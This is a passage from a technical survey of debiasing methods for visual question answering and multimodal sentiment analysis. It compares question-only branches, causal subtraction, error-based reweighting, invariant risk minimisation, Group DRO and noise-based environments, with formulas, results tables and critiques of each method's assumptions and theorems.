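The approach developed in visual question answering, where models often guessed the answer from the question alone. *RUBi* (Cadene, Dancette and colleagues, 2019) adds a branch that receives only the question and multiplies the main model's scores during training. If most bananas in the training data are yellow, the branch favours "yellow" for any question about a banana's colour. In the paper's example, this lowers the main model's loss on a yellow banana from 0.22 to 0.06 and raises it on a green one from 0.69 to 1.20, so the main model learns mostly from the exceptions. *RUBi* removes the branch after training. Accuracy rose from 38.46% to 47.11% on VQA-CP v2, where the common answers change between training and test, but fell from 63.10% to 61.16% on VQA v2, where they stay the same.

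Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, multiply probabilities instead:

$$\hat p\ \propto\ p\cdot b^{\,g(x)}.$$

Here $p$ is the main model's probability for an answer, $b$ is the limited model's, and $g(x)$ is a learned number that sets how much weight the limited model gets on example $x$. With $g$ fixed at 1, accuracy on VQA-CP v2 rose only from 39.18% to 39.93%. With a learned $g$ it reached 48.69%, and adding a penalty that keeps $g$ from shrinking to zero raised it to 52.05%. This last version is usually called LMH. Its weaknesses are that Clark and colleagues chose the strength of the penalty on the test set, and that it reaches only 56.35% on VQA v2, about seven points below its base model.

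*Counterfactual VQA* (Niu, Tang and colleagues, 2020), the source of that second figure, argues against discarding the question-only branch after training, because the question alone helps narrow the possible answers. For example, a question that begins "what colour" rules out every answer that isn't a colour. The paper's method, CF-VQA, keeps the branch and subtracts its prediction at test time. Accuracy rose from 39.74% to 49.74% on VQA-CP v2 and stayed about the same on VQA v2.

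Clark and colleagues' method can also be applied to speaker identity if speakers' names are available in training. The limited model would receive only the name and predict that 80% of Ana's clips and 20% of Ben's are positive, which are log-odds of +1.39 and −1.39. Because the combined prediction already includes these log-odds, the rule that glasses mean a negative opinion couldn't reduce the training loss further, so training wouldn't push the main model to learn it. Researchers would then drop the limited model and use the main model alone on new speakers.

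Multiplying the probabilities with $g=1$ is exact only if the classes are equally common and the shortcut is independent of the rest of the input given the label. For speakers, this independence means that everyone expresses a given sentiment in the same way. The method can therefore correct for differences in speakers' average sentiment, but not in how they express it.

### Total, direct and indirect effects

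CF-VQA and its successors in sentiment analysis describe subtraction in terms of causal effects. Let $Y(t,m)$ be a model's output for text $t$ and fused representation $m$, and let $t^*$ and $m^*$ stand for the absence of input. The total effect is the change in output when the model receives the whole clip:

$$\text{TE}=Y(t,m)-Y(t^*,m^*).$$

The natural direct effect is the change when the text acts alone, while the fused representation stays as it was without input:

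$$\text{NDE}=Y(t,m^*)-Y(t^*,m^*).$$

What remains is the total indirect effect:

$$\text{TIE}=\text{TE}-\text{NDE}=Y(t,m)-Y(t,m^*).$$

Suppose the output is 0 with no input, 1 with the text alone, 1 with the fused representation alone and 3 with both. The total effect is 3, the direct effect is 1 and the indirect effect is 2. With the text switched off, the indirect effect would be only 1, and the direct and indirect effects would no longer add up to 3. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) makes the same point about the two definitions. Subtracting the direct effect from the total effect therefore keeps the extra point that comes from combining text with the other input, whether the combination is a sign of sarcasm or a cross-modal shortcut.

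In medicine, these effects are controversial because estimating them takes assumptions that may be too restrictive, as *On Partial Identification of the Pure Direct Effect* (2015) explains. Nobody can observe a patient whose body responds in some ways as if they had taken a drug and in others as if they hadn't. But with a neural network, researchers can feed in $t$ and $m^*$ together and record the output. The resulting effect on the model's prediction measures how much the model uses the words by themselves, but it doesn't show whether that use is justified.

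### CLUE: subtracting what the words predict alone

Sun and colleagues apply this scheme to sentiment in their 2022 paper, with a method called CLUE. It works as follows:

1. **Text branch.** A simple network reads the word vectors and gives each sentiment class a score $Y_t$.
2. **Fused branch.** An existing sentiment model reads the words, voice and face and gives each class a score $Y_m$.
3. **Training.** CLUE combines the scores as $h(Y_t,Y_m)=\log\sigma(Y_t+Y_m)$, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, and trains this combination to predict the label. It also trains the text branch to predict the label when a learned constant $Y_{m^*}$ replaces the fused scores.
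4. **Prediction.** CLUE chooses the class with the highest value of

$$h(Y_t,Y_m)-\tau\,h(Y_t,Y_{m^*}),$$

where $\tau$ controls how much to subtract.

Sun and colleagues added CLUE to three models, including MAG-BERT, which uses the voice and face to adjust the word representations of a pretrained language model. The table shows Acc2 without and with CLUE, counting neutral clips as non-negative.

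| Model | MOSEI, OOD | MOSI, OOD | MOSEI, in-distribution | MOSI, in-distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAG-BERT | 74.59 → 78.34 | 75.57 → 77.25 | 82.82 → 84.62 | 83.91 → 84.37 |
| MISA | 74.48 → 77.17 | 75.90 → 78.25 | 82.17 → 84.51 | 83.52 → 84.07 |
| Self-MM | 74.68 → 77.76 | 76.70 → 78.75 | 83.71 → 84.52 | 84.14 → 84.31 |

Acc7 also rose in all six OOD comparisons, by 0.9 to 4.2 points. In-distribution, it rose in four comparisons and fell slightly in two.

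The gains on MOSI are uncertain because its OOD test set has only 12 videos. At MOSI's average of about 23 clips per video, a gain of two points amounts to five or six clips. The corresponding MOSEI set has 330 videos, so the gains of 2.7 to 3.8 points there are more reliable.

Subtraction can't explain the in-distribution gains, because Sun and colleagues used the unsubtracted prediction $h(Y_t,Y_m)$ for those tests. They also trained CLUE as a classifier, while the original models predicted a score on a scale. That change, or having a second text model, could explain some of the improvement on both tests. But the text branch seems to matter for the OOD results, because without its separate training loss, accuracy on MOSEI's OOD set was between 73.5% and 74.5%, close to that of the original models.

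Switching between the two predictions is also hard in practice, because a user would have to know in advance whether the training data's links between words and sentiment still hold. Choosing $\tau$ raises the same difficulty, since Sun and colleagues describe tuning their settings on in-distribution validation data, where the shortcut still helps.

CLUE can address part of the speaker problem, because some cues, such as the title of a disliked film or a reviewer's catchphrase, appear in the transcript. The text branch can learn such a cue, and subtraction then reduces the cue's influence. CLUE has no branches for the voice and face, so a model that recognises Ben by his glasses would keep doing so.

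### Is the direct effect of the words all bias?

Two made-up clips can test the premise that the direct effect of the text is the part to remove. In this example, each of the two branches gives a single number for how far it leans towards positive, and the model adds the two numbers. CLUE's formula reduces to this addition when there are two classes with equal and opposite scores and the constant $Y_{m^*}$ is zero.

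| Clip, truly positive | Text branch | Fused branch | Total | Total minus text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contains "movie" | −0.9 | +0.6 | −0.3 | +0.6 |
| Contains "great" | +1.5 | −0.1 | +1.4 | −0.1 |

In the first clip, the text branch is wrong because of the word "movie", and subtraction corrects the answer. In the second, the text branch is right because the speaker did call the film great. The fused branch is slightly off, perhaps because the speaker has a flat voice, and subtraction turns a correct answer into an error.

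Partial subtraction would classify both clips correctly. With weight $\tau$, the result is the fused score plus $(1-\tau)$ times the text score, so $\tau=0.5$ gives +0.15 for "movie" and +0.65 for "great". Suppose, though, that a third positive clip has a text score of +0.9, again from "great", and a fused score of −0.6, which are the "movie" clip's scores with the signs reversed. The "movie" clip is classified correctly only if $\tau$ is above one third, and the third clip only if it is below. No single value works for both, because the text branch's score doesn't indicate whether it came from evidence or from a shortcut.

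CLUE's fused branch also receives the words, so genuine textual evidence could survive the subtraction. But the branches train together, and once the text branch predicts the label correctly from "great", little error remains for the fused branch to learn the word from. The same competition can leave a modality unused when it is learned more slowly.

Their ablation also suggests that the direct effect contains real evidence. A version trained without the fused branch's loss scored 80.31% in-distribution and 65.49% on the OOD set. The scores are identical for all three base models, so they evidently come from the text branch alone. The 15-point drop shows how much this branch depends on links that fail on the OOD set. But a branch that had learned only those links would probably score below 65.49% on a set built to change them, although the set's class balance could also affect the figure.

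Subtraction can even reverse the words' influence. In one of Sun and colleagues' examples, both branches favour "positive", yet CLUE correctly predicts "negative". In the additive version, this requires a $\tau$ above 1 or a constant that itself favours "positive". With $\tau$ above 1, positive words count as evidence of a negative opinion. This can help on a test where many of the training links are reversed, but it would be a poor rule for ordinary clips.

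Clark and colleagues produced a similar overcorrection in an artificial experiment. They added a token to each example that usually matched the label in 80% of examples and was random in the rest. A second token marked which case applied. With $g$ fixed at 1, the main model learned to counteract the limited one where the first token was random. On test data, it gave the class named by that token an average probability of 22.5%, where an unbiased model would give 33%. Learning $g$ raised the average to 34.5%, because the limited model could then be switched off for the random examples. CLUE, by contrast, uses the same $\tau$ for every clip.

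### MCIS: subtracting label and context bias

A method from Yang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Multimodal Sentiment Analysis Debiasing via Bias Purification*, narrows down what to subtract. MCIS needs no extra branch and no new training. It runs an existing model $\mathcal F$ three times on different inputs and computes

$$\mathcal F(t,a,v)-\hat\lambda\,\mathcal F(\bar t,\bar a,\bar v)-\tilde\lambda\,\mathcal F(\tilde t,0,0).$$

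The middle term is the model's output for the average features of the training set. It represents label bias, the tendency to predict whichever sentiment is more common. In the last term, $\tilde t$ is the transcript with its main content words masked, which removes about 69% of the words, and zeros replace the voice and face. This term represents context bias, the influence of words that supposedly carry little meaning. Yang and colleagues choose the weights $\hat\lambda$ and $\tilde\lambda$ between −2 and 2 to maximise the F1 score on validation data.

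The label term is the same for every clip, so it shifts all scores by the same amount. If the model gives the average input a score of 0.3 and $\hat\lambda$ is 0.5, every score drops by 0.15. This moves the boundary between positive and negative but doesn't change how the clips rank.

The context term varies between clips, but the way it divides words is open to the same objection as CLUE. In one example, Yang and colleagues count "good" as a context word because it appears more often in positive training clips. But people mostly use "good" to praise things, so this link is hardly spurious.

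They tested MCIS only on the standard test sets. On MOSI, it raised Acc2 by 1.1 to 1.2 points for MMIM, DMD and CubeMLP (which uses simple layers to mix features across time and modalities). The table gives Acc2 on MOSEI for all five models, including results with both weights fixed at 1.

| Model | Original | Both weights at 1 | Tuned weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| MulT | 82.7 | 83.0 | 84.3 |
| MISA | 84.4 | 83.8 | 85.8 |
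| MMIM | 85.1 | 84.4 | 86.7 |
| CubeMLP | 84.2 | 84.4 | 86.2 |
| DMD | 85.6 | 86.0 | 87.3 |

Subtracting the two biases in full barely changes average accuracy, which is 84.3% compared with 84.4% without subtraction. The entire 1.7-point average gain therefore depends on tuning the weights. Because the validation and training data come from the same source, tuning favors any weights that improve accuracy on similar data, including negative weights that would strengthen a cue instead of removing it.

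Another ablation supports the same conclusion. When Yang and colleagues masked every word in the context term, MCIS kept between 67% and 77% of its F1 gain on MOSEI. With no words, voice or face, that term can depend on little more than sentence length, so most of the gain doesn't come from removing the influence of particular words. Masking only the content words did better than masking every word in all five models, and this smaller additional gain might come from removing that influence. MCIS may be a way to recalibrate a model with little compute, but these results don't show that it helps when the links between words and sentiment change.

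### Inverse-probability weighting

Subtraction corrects a model's predictions after training. Weighting changes what the model learns, by making some clips count more than others. Suppose a dataset has 50 negative clips, 40 of which contain "movie", and 50 positive clips, 10 of which do. Inverse-probability weighting (IPW) divides each clip's weight by the probability of its cue given its label. To keep the total at 100, one can also multiply by the cue's overall probability, here 0.5:

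$$w=\frac{P(\text{cue})}{P(\text{cue}\mid\text{label})}.$$

Each of the 40 negative clips with "movie" gets a weight of $0.5/0.8=0.625$, and each of the 10 positive ones gets $0.5/0.2=2.5$. Each group now has a total weight of 25, so the word no longer predicts the label. Calculating these weights requires knowing the cue and having some clips where it appears with the less common label.

### GEAR: estimating the shortcut from easy clips

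Sun, Ni and colleagues designed GEAR for cases where nobody has listed the shortcut cues. It has two feature extractors for each modality, one meant to capture robust features, such as a smile, and the other to capture biased features, such as a background.

#### A loss that favours easy clips

Each biased extractor feeds a small predictor, whose score for the clip is $\hat y_B$. Its loss is a variant of the absolute error that multiplies the usual gradient by

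$$\frac{2}{1+e^{|y-\hat y_B|}}.$$

A clip counts fully if the predictor gets it exactly right, 54% as much if the prediction is off by 1 point, and 10% as much if it is off by 3 points. Training therefore favors the clips that the predictor can already fit. Sun, Ni and colleagues base this weighting on an observation from earlier work that models learn biased features sooner than robust ones.

#### Swapping biased features

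GEAR joins the robust vector of one clip to the biased vector of another, for example pairing a smile with a purple background. This helps the extractors separate smiles from the yellow backgrounds that usually accompany them. The main model must still predict the label of the clip that supplied the robust vector, and the biased predictor must predict the label of the other clip. This swapping starts after several rounds of training, once the vectors are reasonably well separated.

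#### Weights from the biased predictors' errors

Let $e$ be the main model's error on a clip and $e_B$ the smallest error among the three biased predictors. (A second version uses their average error.) GEAR gives the clip the weight

$$w=\frac{1}{1+k\,e/e_B},$$

where $k$ is a constant. With $k=1$ this is $e_B/(e_B+e)$. If a biased predictor is off by 0.2 and the main model by 0.8, the weight is 0.2. If they are off by 1.5 and 0.5, it is 0.75.

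Sun, Ni and colleagues call this IPW, but the ratio $e/e_B$ can be greater than 1, so it isn't a probability. In the "movie" example, weighting guarantees that the cue stops predicting the label, but there is no such guarantee here.

### GEAR's results on four OOD test sets

Sun, Ni and colleagues made four out-of-distribution (OOD) sets from each dataset's ordinary test set by discarding clips. In the text set, each word appears about equally often in positive and negative clips. For the audio and video sets, they grouped clips with similar measurements into 100 clusters and balanced the labels within each cluster. The fourth set balances the labels for both words and clusters. The table compares GEAR's Acc2, calculated without neutral clips, with the highest score among six other models.

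| Test set | MOSEI, GEAR | MOSEI, best other | MOSI, GEAR | MOSI, best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | 85.88 | 85.47 | 84.96 | 84.81 |
| OOD text | 82.33 | 81.23 | 82.10 | 81.28 |
| OOD audio | 83.48 | 81.81 | 84.31 | 84.37 |
| OOD video | 83.05 | 81.70 | 84.39 | 83.76 |
| OOD all three | 81.22 | 79.60 | 82.09 | 80.54 |

GEAR leads on seven of the eight OOD sets, by 0.6 to 1.7 points, and its lead on the in-distribution tests is smaller. One would expect this pattern from a method that reduces reliance on shortcuts. The differences on MOSI are again small in absolute terms, since one point is at most seven clips. CLUE, one of the six other models, averaged 81.80% across the four MOSI sets, below three models with no debiasing.

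Removing the weights from GEAR lowered accuracy on the fully balanced set by 2.4 points on MOSEI and 0.7 on MOSI. Without them, GEAR still scored 81.37% on MOSI, higher than every other model, so about half of its lead there came from other parts of the design. Removing the special loss lowered accuracy by 1.3 points on MOSEI and 2.0 on MOSI, and removing the swap lowered it by 0.9 and 0.6.

The paper's account of what GEAR ignores is less convincing. In one example, Self-MM wrongly classifies a smiling woman in front of a white wall as negative, while GEAR classifies her correctly. Sun, Ni and colleagues attribute Self-MM's error to the wall, because 22 of the 35 training videos with white backgrounds are mostly negative. If positive and negative videos were equally common, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 18% of the time. A model can still learn an accidental link,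 but GEAR and Self-MM take hand-crafted visual measurements as input, and these may not include the wall.

GEAR could in principle discount a speaker's identity without speaker labels. Pitch and face shape stay much the same throughout a video, which makes them easy to learn, so the biased audio and video extractors may well capture them. The published tests don't measure whether they do.

### When easy clips are honestly easy

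Weighting and subtraction both discount what a limited model can easily predict, but a clip can be easy to predict because the speaker is clear. Suppose someone says "I love this film" and the label is +2. The biased text predictor gives 1.8 and the main model 1.4, so with $k=1$ the clip's weight is $0.2/(0.2+0.6)=0.25$. A clip with the label −2, on which the word "movie" leads the same predictors to −1.8 and −1.4, gets the same weight. Models have been observed to learn biased features first, but "love" is easy to learn too, so early learning doesn't show that a feature is biased.

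Some clips are hard because their labels are wrong. GEAR trains its biased predictors with a loss adapted from generalised cross-entropy, a 2018 loss for noisy labels that gives less weight to examples the model fits poorly. The biased predictors will therefore tend to have large errors on mislabelled clips. A scheme that weighted clips only by these errors would give the mislabelled ones some of the highest weights.

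GEAR's weight offers partial protection against wrong labels because it also depends on the main model's error. If a biased predictor misses a wrong label by 2.5 points and the main model misses it by 3.5, the clip's weight is 0.42. But if the main model later memorises the label and misses it by only 0.5, the weight rises to 0.83. The protection is weakest in a large network trained on few clips, because such a network can memorise many of its labels.

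Clark and colleagues acknowledge that their methods reduce what a model learns from any example the limited model already solves, which in effect shrinks the training set. They write that training would ideally force the model to solve these examples by other means, but they suspect this would require much finer control over how the model reaches its answers.

The loss of accuracy on ordinary examples can be small. Clark and colleagues also tested simple weighting, in which an example counts less the more confident the limited model is in the correct answer. They used it to train BERT, a pretrained language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Accuracy rose from 62.40% to 69.19% on sentence pairs that mislead models relying on shared words, and fell only from 84.24% to 83.54% on ordinary pairs.

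GEAR also misses shortcuts that combine modalities, because each biased predictor receives only one modality. In the made-up table of "movie" and blue backgrounds, neither cue is useful alone. Suppose the labels are +1 and −1, and all three biased predictors therefore output 0 and are off by 1. A main model that uses the combination might be off by 0.5 on the 88 clips that follow the rule and by 1.5 on the 12 exceptions. GEAR would then give a weight of 0.67 to the clips that follow the shortcut and 0.40 to those that break it, which is the reverse of the intended weighting.

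Weighting also depends on having enough exceptions to the shortcut. In another artificial experiment, Clark and colleagues added a token that nearly always ruled out one of three answers. The limited model gave the correct answer a probability of about 50% in almost every example, so the weights were nearly equal. Accuracy reached only 70.36%, compared with 77.33% for multiplying the probabilities. In the clinical interviews about depression, recognising the voice gives the right diagnosis for every training clip, so there are no exceptions to weight more heavily.

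## Keeping only features that stay stable across environments

Subtraction and weighting rely on a limited model to find the shortcut, and such a model can't distinguish a misleading cue from a reliable one that is easy to learn. Another approach compares environments, which are parts of the data collected under different conditions. An environment might be one speaker, one studio or one dataset. If a cue predicts the label well in one environment and less well in another, a model probably shouldn't rely on it with new people.

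The made-up accuracies below show how the comparison helps. Half of the clips in each environment are positive, and each rule is equally accurate on positive and negative clips.

| Rule | First training environment | Second training environment | New environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A blue background means positive | 90% | 80% | 10% |
| A smile means positive | 75% | 75% | 75% |

If the two training environments have the same number of clips, a model trained on all the clips together would favour the background, which is right 85% of the time. Only the comparison between environments suggests that the smile is safer.

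Shuffling the data destroys this evidence. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) point out in *Invariant Risk Minimization* that the original NIST collection of handwritten digits came from different writers under different conditions, but that the popular MNIST version mixes the writers evenly. Randomly splitting MOSI's clips mixes the speakers in the same way.

### Invariant risk minimisation

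Arjovsky and colleagues look for a representation $\Phi$ on which one classifier $w$ is the best possible in every environment at once. With the usual loss functions, this means that the average label for a given value of $\Phi$ is the same in all environments where that value occurs. If $R^e$ is the average loss in environment $e$, the objective of invariant risk minimisation (IRM) is

$$\min_{\Phi,w}\ \sum_e R^e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w}R^e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{for every } e.$$

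This is hard to solve, because checking the condition requires finding the best classifier for each environment every time $\Phi$ changes. The practical version lets $\Phi$ make the prediction itself and adds a penalty:

$$\min_{\Phi}\ \sum_e\Big[R^e(\Phi)+\lambda\big\lVert\nabla_{w\mid w=1}R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\big\rVert^2\Big].$$

The penalty is zero if multiplying all the predictions by a number slightly above or below 1 would not reduce the loss in any environment. A model that predicts from the blue background with 85% confidence has a nonzero penalty, because its confidence is too low in the first environment and too high in the second.

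IRM requires an environment label for every training clip, but nobody has to name the misleading cue. New clips need no environment label.

The method can still fail when there are few environments. Suppose a second spurious cue, the word "movie", is right 80% of the time in the first environment and 90% in the second, the reverse of the background cue, and that the two cues are independent given the label. In both environments, a clip is positive 97% of the time when both cues indicate that it is, and half of the time when they disagree. A model that counts how many of the cues indicate "positive" therefore meets the IRM condition exactly, and its accuracy is 85%, compared with 75% for the smile. A third environment in which both cues were right only 60% of the time would reveal that the model's predictions are not stable.

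For a linear model with $d$ features, each environment contributes one equation, so $m$ environments generally leave a family of solutions with at least $d-m$ dimensions. With hundreds of features, two environments narrow the solutions very little. *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) notes that the main guarantee for new environments covers only linear models and requires sufficiently diverse training environments. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) analyses how invariant risk minimization can fail.

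### The worst-group objective

Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) minimises the loss on whichever group of training examples the model handles worst:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{g}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}\big[\ell(\theta;(x,y))\big].$$

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) reports experiments in which each group combines one value of a known spurious cue with one label. Waterbirds, for example, consists of bird photographs pasted onto backgrounds of land or water, and only 56 of its 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. CelebA tests whether a model that judges hair colour relies on gender. MultiNLI tests whether a model treats words such as "never" as a sign that two sentences contradict each other. The table compares the better of the paper's ordinary models with Group DRO.

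| Dataset | Worst group, ordinary | Worst group, Group DRO | All examples, ordinary | All examples, Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 60.0% | 86.0% | 97.3% | 93.2% |
| CelebA | 41.1% | 88.3% | 94.8% | 91.8% |
| MultiNLI | 66.0% | 77.7% | 82.8% | 81.4% |

These Group DRO models were trained with early stopping. When Sagawa and colleagues trained the networks until they fitted nearly every example, Group DRO and ordinary training both reached 41.1% accuracy on the worst CelebA group. A network that fits every training example has almost no loss in any group, so Group DRO has almost no worst-group loss left to reduce. The same could easily happen when a large pretrained network is trained on a dataset as small as MOSI.

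To protect against a shortcut, group DRO needs researchers to identify it and label it in every clip, whereas IRM needs only environment labels. In the blue-background example, if the groups were the two environments, the background rule's worst-group accuracy would be 80% and the smile rule's 75%, so group DRO would favour the background rule. If the groups were instead formed from background and sentiment, the background rule would fail on every positive clip without a blue wall, and group DRO would favour the smile rule.

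Speakers could define the groups too, but these groups would be tiny. A MOSI speaker who is negative in 80% of their clips typically has only five positive ones. The objective could concentrate on five clips that are hard because their labels are wrong.

### CmIR: environments made from noise

Sentiment datasets rarely come with environment labels. CmIR, a method introduced by Mai and Han (2026), in *Learning Invariant Modality Representation for Robust Multimodal Learning*, creates artificial environments by adding random noise to the features. It works as follows:

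1. **Features.** A separate network for each modality $m$ turns the clip into a vector $X_m$.
2. **Split.** An encoder divides $X_m$ into a stable part $Z_m^{\text{inv}}$ and an unstable part $Z_m^{\text{spu}}$.
3. **Noisy copies.** CmIR makes copies $X_m+\alpha^{(e)}\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is Gaussian noise and $\alpha^{(e)}$ sets its strength in environment $e$. The strength in environment 2 is twice that in environment 1, and so on.
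4. **Prediction.** A small network predicts the label from the stable parts of all the modalities.

Training minimises the prediction loss plus three further losses for each modality:

$$L=L_{\text{pred}}+\sum_m\big(\lambda_1R_{\text{inv}}^{(m)}+\lambda_2R_{\text{dec}}^{(m)}+\lambda_3R_{\text{rec}}^{(m)}\big).$$

The invariance loss $R_{\text{inv}}$ sums the differences between the stable parts of a clip's copies. The decorrelation loss $R_{\text{dec}}$ penalises correlation between the stable and unstable parts. The reconstruction loss $R_{\text{rec}}$ is the squared error when a decoder rebuilds $X_m$ from the two parts, and it keeps the encoder from discarding information.

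In experiments on MOSI, Mai and Han removed the losses one at a time. The plain model predicts directly from $X_m$. MAE is the average error on the scale from −3 to +3.

| Version | Acc7 | Acc2 | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 46.3 | 85.8 | 0.681 |
| Without the invariance loss | 45.7 | 86.7 | 0.652 |
| Without the decorrelation loss | 45.7 | 86.9 | 0.671 |
| Without the reconstruction loss | 47.7 | 88.1 | 0.623 |
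| Full CmIR | 49.8 | 89.6 | 0.616 |

The full method scores 3.8 points higher on Acc2 than the plain model, a difference of at most 26 of the 686 test clips. Removing the losses one at a time lowers Acc2 by 2.9, 2.7 and 1.5 points. These drops add up to nearly twice the total gain, so each loss must help mainly in combination with the others.

A gain on MOSI's ordinary test set could come from better generalisation of any kind. Training on noisy copies is a common way to reduce overfitting, and the ablation doesn't include a plain model trained on the same copies, so it is unclear how much of the gain this training would produce on its own.

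### Noise is not a new speaker

Adding noise to a clip of Ben leaves his voice, his habits and the film he is reviewing unchanged. In the MOSI experiment, Mai and Han used only one noise level, so the two "environments" were the original clips and one noisy copy of each.

A linear encoder shows what the invariance loss rewards. If one number in the stable part is $z=a\cdot x$ and the noise is equally strong in every feature, the average difference between the clean and noisy values is

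$$\mathbb{E}\,\lvert z_{\text{noisy}}-z\rvert=\alpha\lVert a\rVert\sqrt{2/\pi}.$$

The loss therefore penalises large weights, whichever features they apply to. Suppose one voice feature differs by 2 units between two groups of speakers, while another rises by 0.5 whenever anyone is displeased. To shift $z$ by 1, the encoder needs a weight of 0.5 on the first feature or 2 on the second, so the penalty for using displeasure is four times the penalty for using identity. CmIR's encoder isn't linear, and earlier layers can rescale the features, but nothing in the loss favours expression over identity.

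The strength of the noise also matters little. Mai and Han report good performance on MOSI's OOD set for base noise levels from 1 down to one ten-millionth. Acc2 was 84.4% at both 0.001 and the default of 0.1. A copy with noise of one ten-millionth is practically identical to the original, so it can hardly represent different recording conditions, let alone a different person.

A probe confirms that CmIR separates noise from sentiment. On MOSEI, the squared error in predicting the noise level was 0.87 using the unstable part and 2.04 using the stable part. Noise levels ran from 1 to 5, so always guessing 3 would give an error of 2.0 if the levels were equally common. The stable part is therefore almost useless for predicting the noise level. The unstable part is equally uninformative about sentiment, with an accuracy of 62.8%, the same as calling every clip positive.

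Mai and Han don't report a probe that predicts the speaker from the stable part. Such a probe would be more relevant to their motivating example, in which the plain model misjudges someone who smiles while making a negative comment. They acknowledge that simulated environments may miss the complexity of real changes in data and suggest using datasets with several real environments.

### What CmIR's theorems establish

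Mai and Han support the method with three theorems. The first defines the stable representation as the one whose relation to the label varies least across environments. But a representation that is the same for every clip also fits this definition if positive clips are equally common in every environment. Arjovsky and colleagues had already noted that predicting from no features is invariant but has little predictive power.

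#### Independence from the environment

The second theorem assumes that the label is independent of the environment and concludes that the stable part is too. The assumption holds for random noise because any clip can receive any noise level. It fails on MOSI if the environments are speakers, as Wang and colleagues' chi-square test of speaker and sentiment shows. Making the stable part fully independent of the speaker would also be undesirable, since it would cap accuracy at 70% for Ana and Ben.

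The proof has a gap even when the assumption holds. It relies on the claim that if the distribution of the stable part differed between environments, the share of positive labels would differ too. But the share can stay the same. For example, the stable part could take the values 1, 2 and 3, which correspond to a 20%, 50% and 80% chance of a positive label. If one environment contains only 2s and another contains equal numbers of 1s and 3s, half of the clips are positive in both, although the stable part is distributed differently.

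#### Lower worst-case error

According to the third theorem, a predictor based on the stable representation has a lower worst-case loss than one based on the raw features. The theorem assumes that the representation has the same relation to the label in every environment, that it contains more than some fixed amount of information about the input, and that the loss is bounded and changes smoothly enough.

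A counterexample meets all three conditions. Suppose the representation records the room's background hum in detail, and the hum is unrelated to sentiment in every environment. The representation then contains plenty of information about the input and none about the label. If half the labels in each environment are 0 and half are 1, any predictor based on the hum has an average absolute error of 0.5 in every environment. A predictor that uses the raw transcript and is right on 75% of clips in every environment has an error of 0.25. The stable representation therefore gives a higher error in every environment, including the worst one.

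The proof relies on the bound

$$I(Y;Z)\ \ge\ I(Y;X)-\big[H(X)-I(X;Z)\big],$$

where $H(X)$ is the total information in the input and the bracket is the amount that $Z$ loses. A positive or negative label contains at most 1 bit, so the bound guarantees nothing once $Z$ has lost 1 bit of the input. A method that discards backgrounds and voices will lose far more.

The last step of the proof also needs a condition that the theorem doesn't state. The raw predictor's loss must vary between test environments by more than the number of environments times an error term. If the loss is at most 1 and the environments are 31 test speakers, the error term must be below about 0.03. Mai and Han say this condition is typically satisfied.

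These problems affect the guarantee more than the method. CmIR also trains the stable part to predict sentiment, so encoding only the room's hum would not be enough.

### MMCI and CaMIB: separation without environments

Two related models from 2025 try to separate causal from shortcut features using only the sentiment labels, without environments or speaker labels. Their papers share several authors with each other and one with CmIR.

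MMCI, the model in *Disentangling Bias by Modeling Intra- and Inter-modal Causal Attention*, represents a clip as a graph. It links grammatically related words, neighbouring moments of sound or video, and moments that occur together in different modalities. A small network gives each link a causal weight and a shortcut weight that sum to 1. MMCI combines the features twice, once with each set of weights, to produce a causal representation $H_c$ and a shortcut representation $H_s$.

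CaMIB, the model in *Towards Minimal Causal Representations for Human Multimodal Language Understanding*, compresses each modality with an information bottleneck. It then fuses the modalities and multiplies every number in the fused representation by a learned value between 0 and 1. The result is the causal part, and the remainder is the shortcut part.

Both models train on three main losses:

- The causal part must predict the label.
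- The shortcut part must give a prediction that reveals nothing about the label, such as equal probabilities for every class.
- The causal part of one clip, added to the shortcut part of another, must still predict the first clip's label. This random recombination is meant to approximate back-door adjustment.

None of these losses can detect a shortcut that predicts the training labels. The MMCI paper gives the example of the word "also", which appears mostly in positive MOSI training clips. Suppose that clips with "also" are positive 80% of the time and clips without it 20% of the time, and that the labels are +1 and −1. Using the word in the causal part lowers the squared error from 1 to 0.64, while using it in the shortcut part would raise that part's loss from 0 to about 0.22. Both losses therefore push "also" into the causal part, and recombination doesn't remove it because only the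 shortcut part is replaced. The models thus separate information that predicts the training labels from information that doesn't.

CaMIB also trains its causal part to be closer to what the paper calls an instrumental variable. In statistics, an instrument must be independent of the confounders, as when a lottery decides who receives a treatment. CaMIB computes its instrument from the clip's own features by self-attention, so the instrument can contain the same shortcuts as the clip.

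Both models nevertheless do well on the MOSI OOD set that Sun and colleagues built to test CLUE. ITHP, an earlier bottleneck model without causal losses, uses the same pretrained language model as CaMIB. The scores are binary accuracy (Acc2) and exclude neutral clips.

| Model | MOSI | MOSI, OOD | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITHP | 88.2 | 81.3 | 6.9 |
| MMCI | 89.3 | 83.3 | 6.0 |
| CaMIB | 89.8 | 84.4 | 5.4 |

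The two models lead ITHP by 1.1 and 1.6 points on the ordinary test and by 2.0 and 3.1 points on the OOD test, as one would expect if they used fewer shortcuts. But the OOD set has only 12 videos, and the leads there amount to roughly six and nine clips. MMCI also did slightly better than SuCI, which averages over speaker prototypes, by 0.9 points when trained on MOSI and tested on MOSEI and by 1.3 points when trained on MOSEI and tested on MOSI.

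The ablations suggest that much of the benefit comes from parts of the designs other than the separation of causal and shortcut features. On the ordinary MOSI test, MMCI's Acc2 fell by 0.9 points without this separation, and by 3.8 points when one shared network replaced the separate treatment of links within each modality. For CaMIB, removing the loss that keeps label information out of the shortcut part caused the smallest drop of any change.

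### Why the data don't determine the split

Any method that divides a representation into meaningful parts has to resolve an ambiguity. Suppose a clip has two independent features with equal spread, $z_1$ for expression and $z_2$ for a trait of the speaker. A model could store them separately, or it could store two mixtures:

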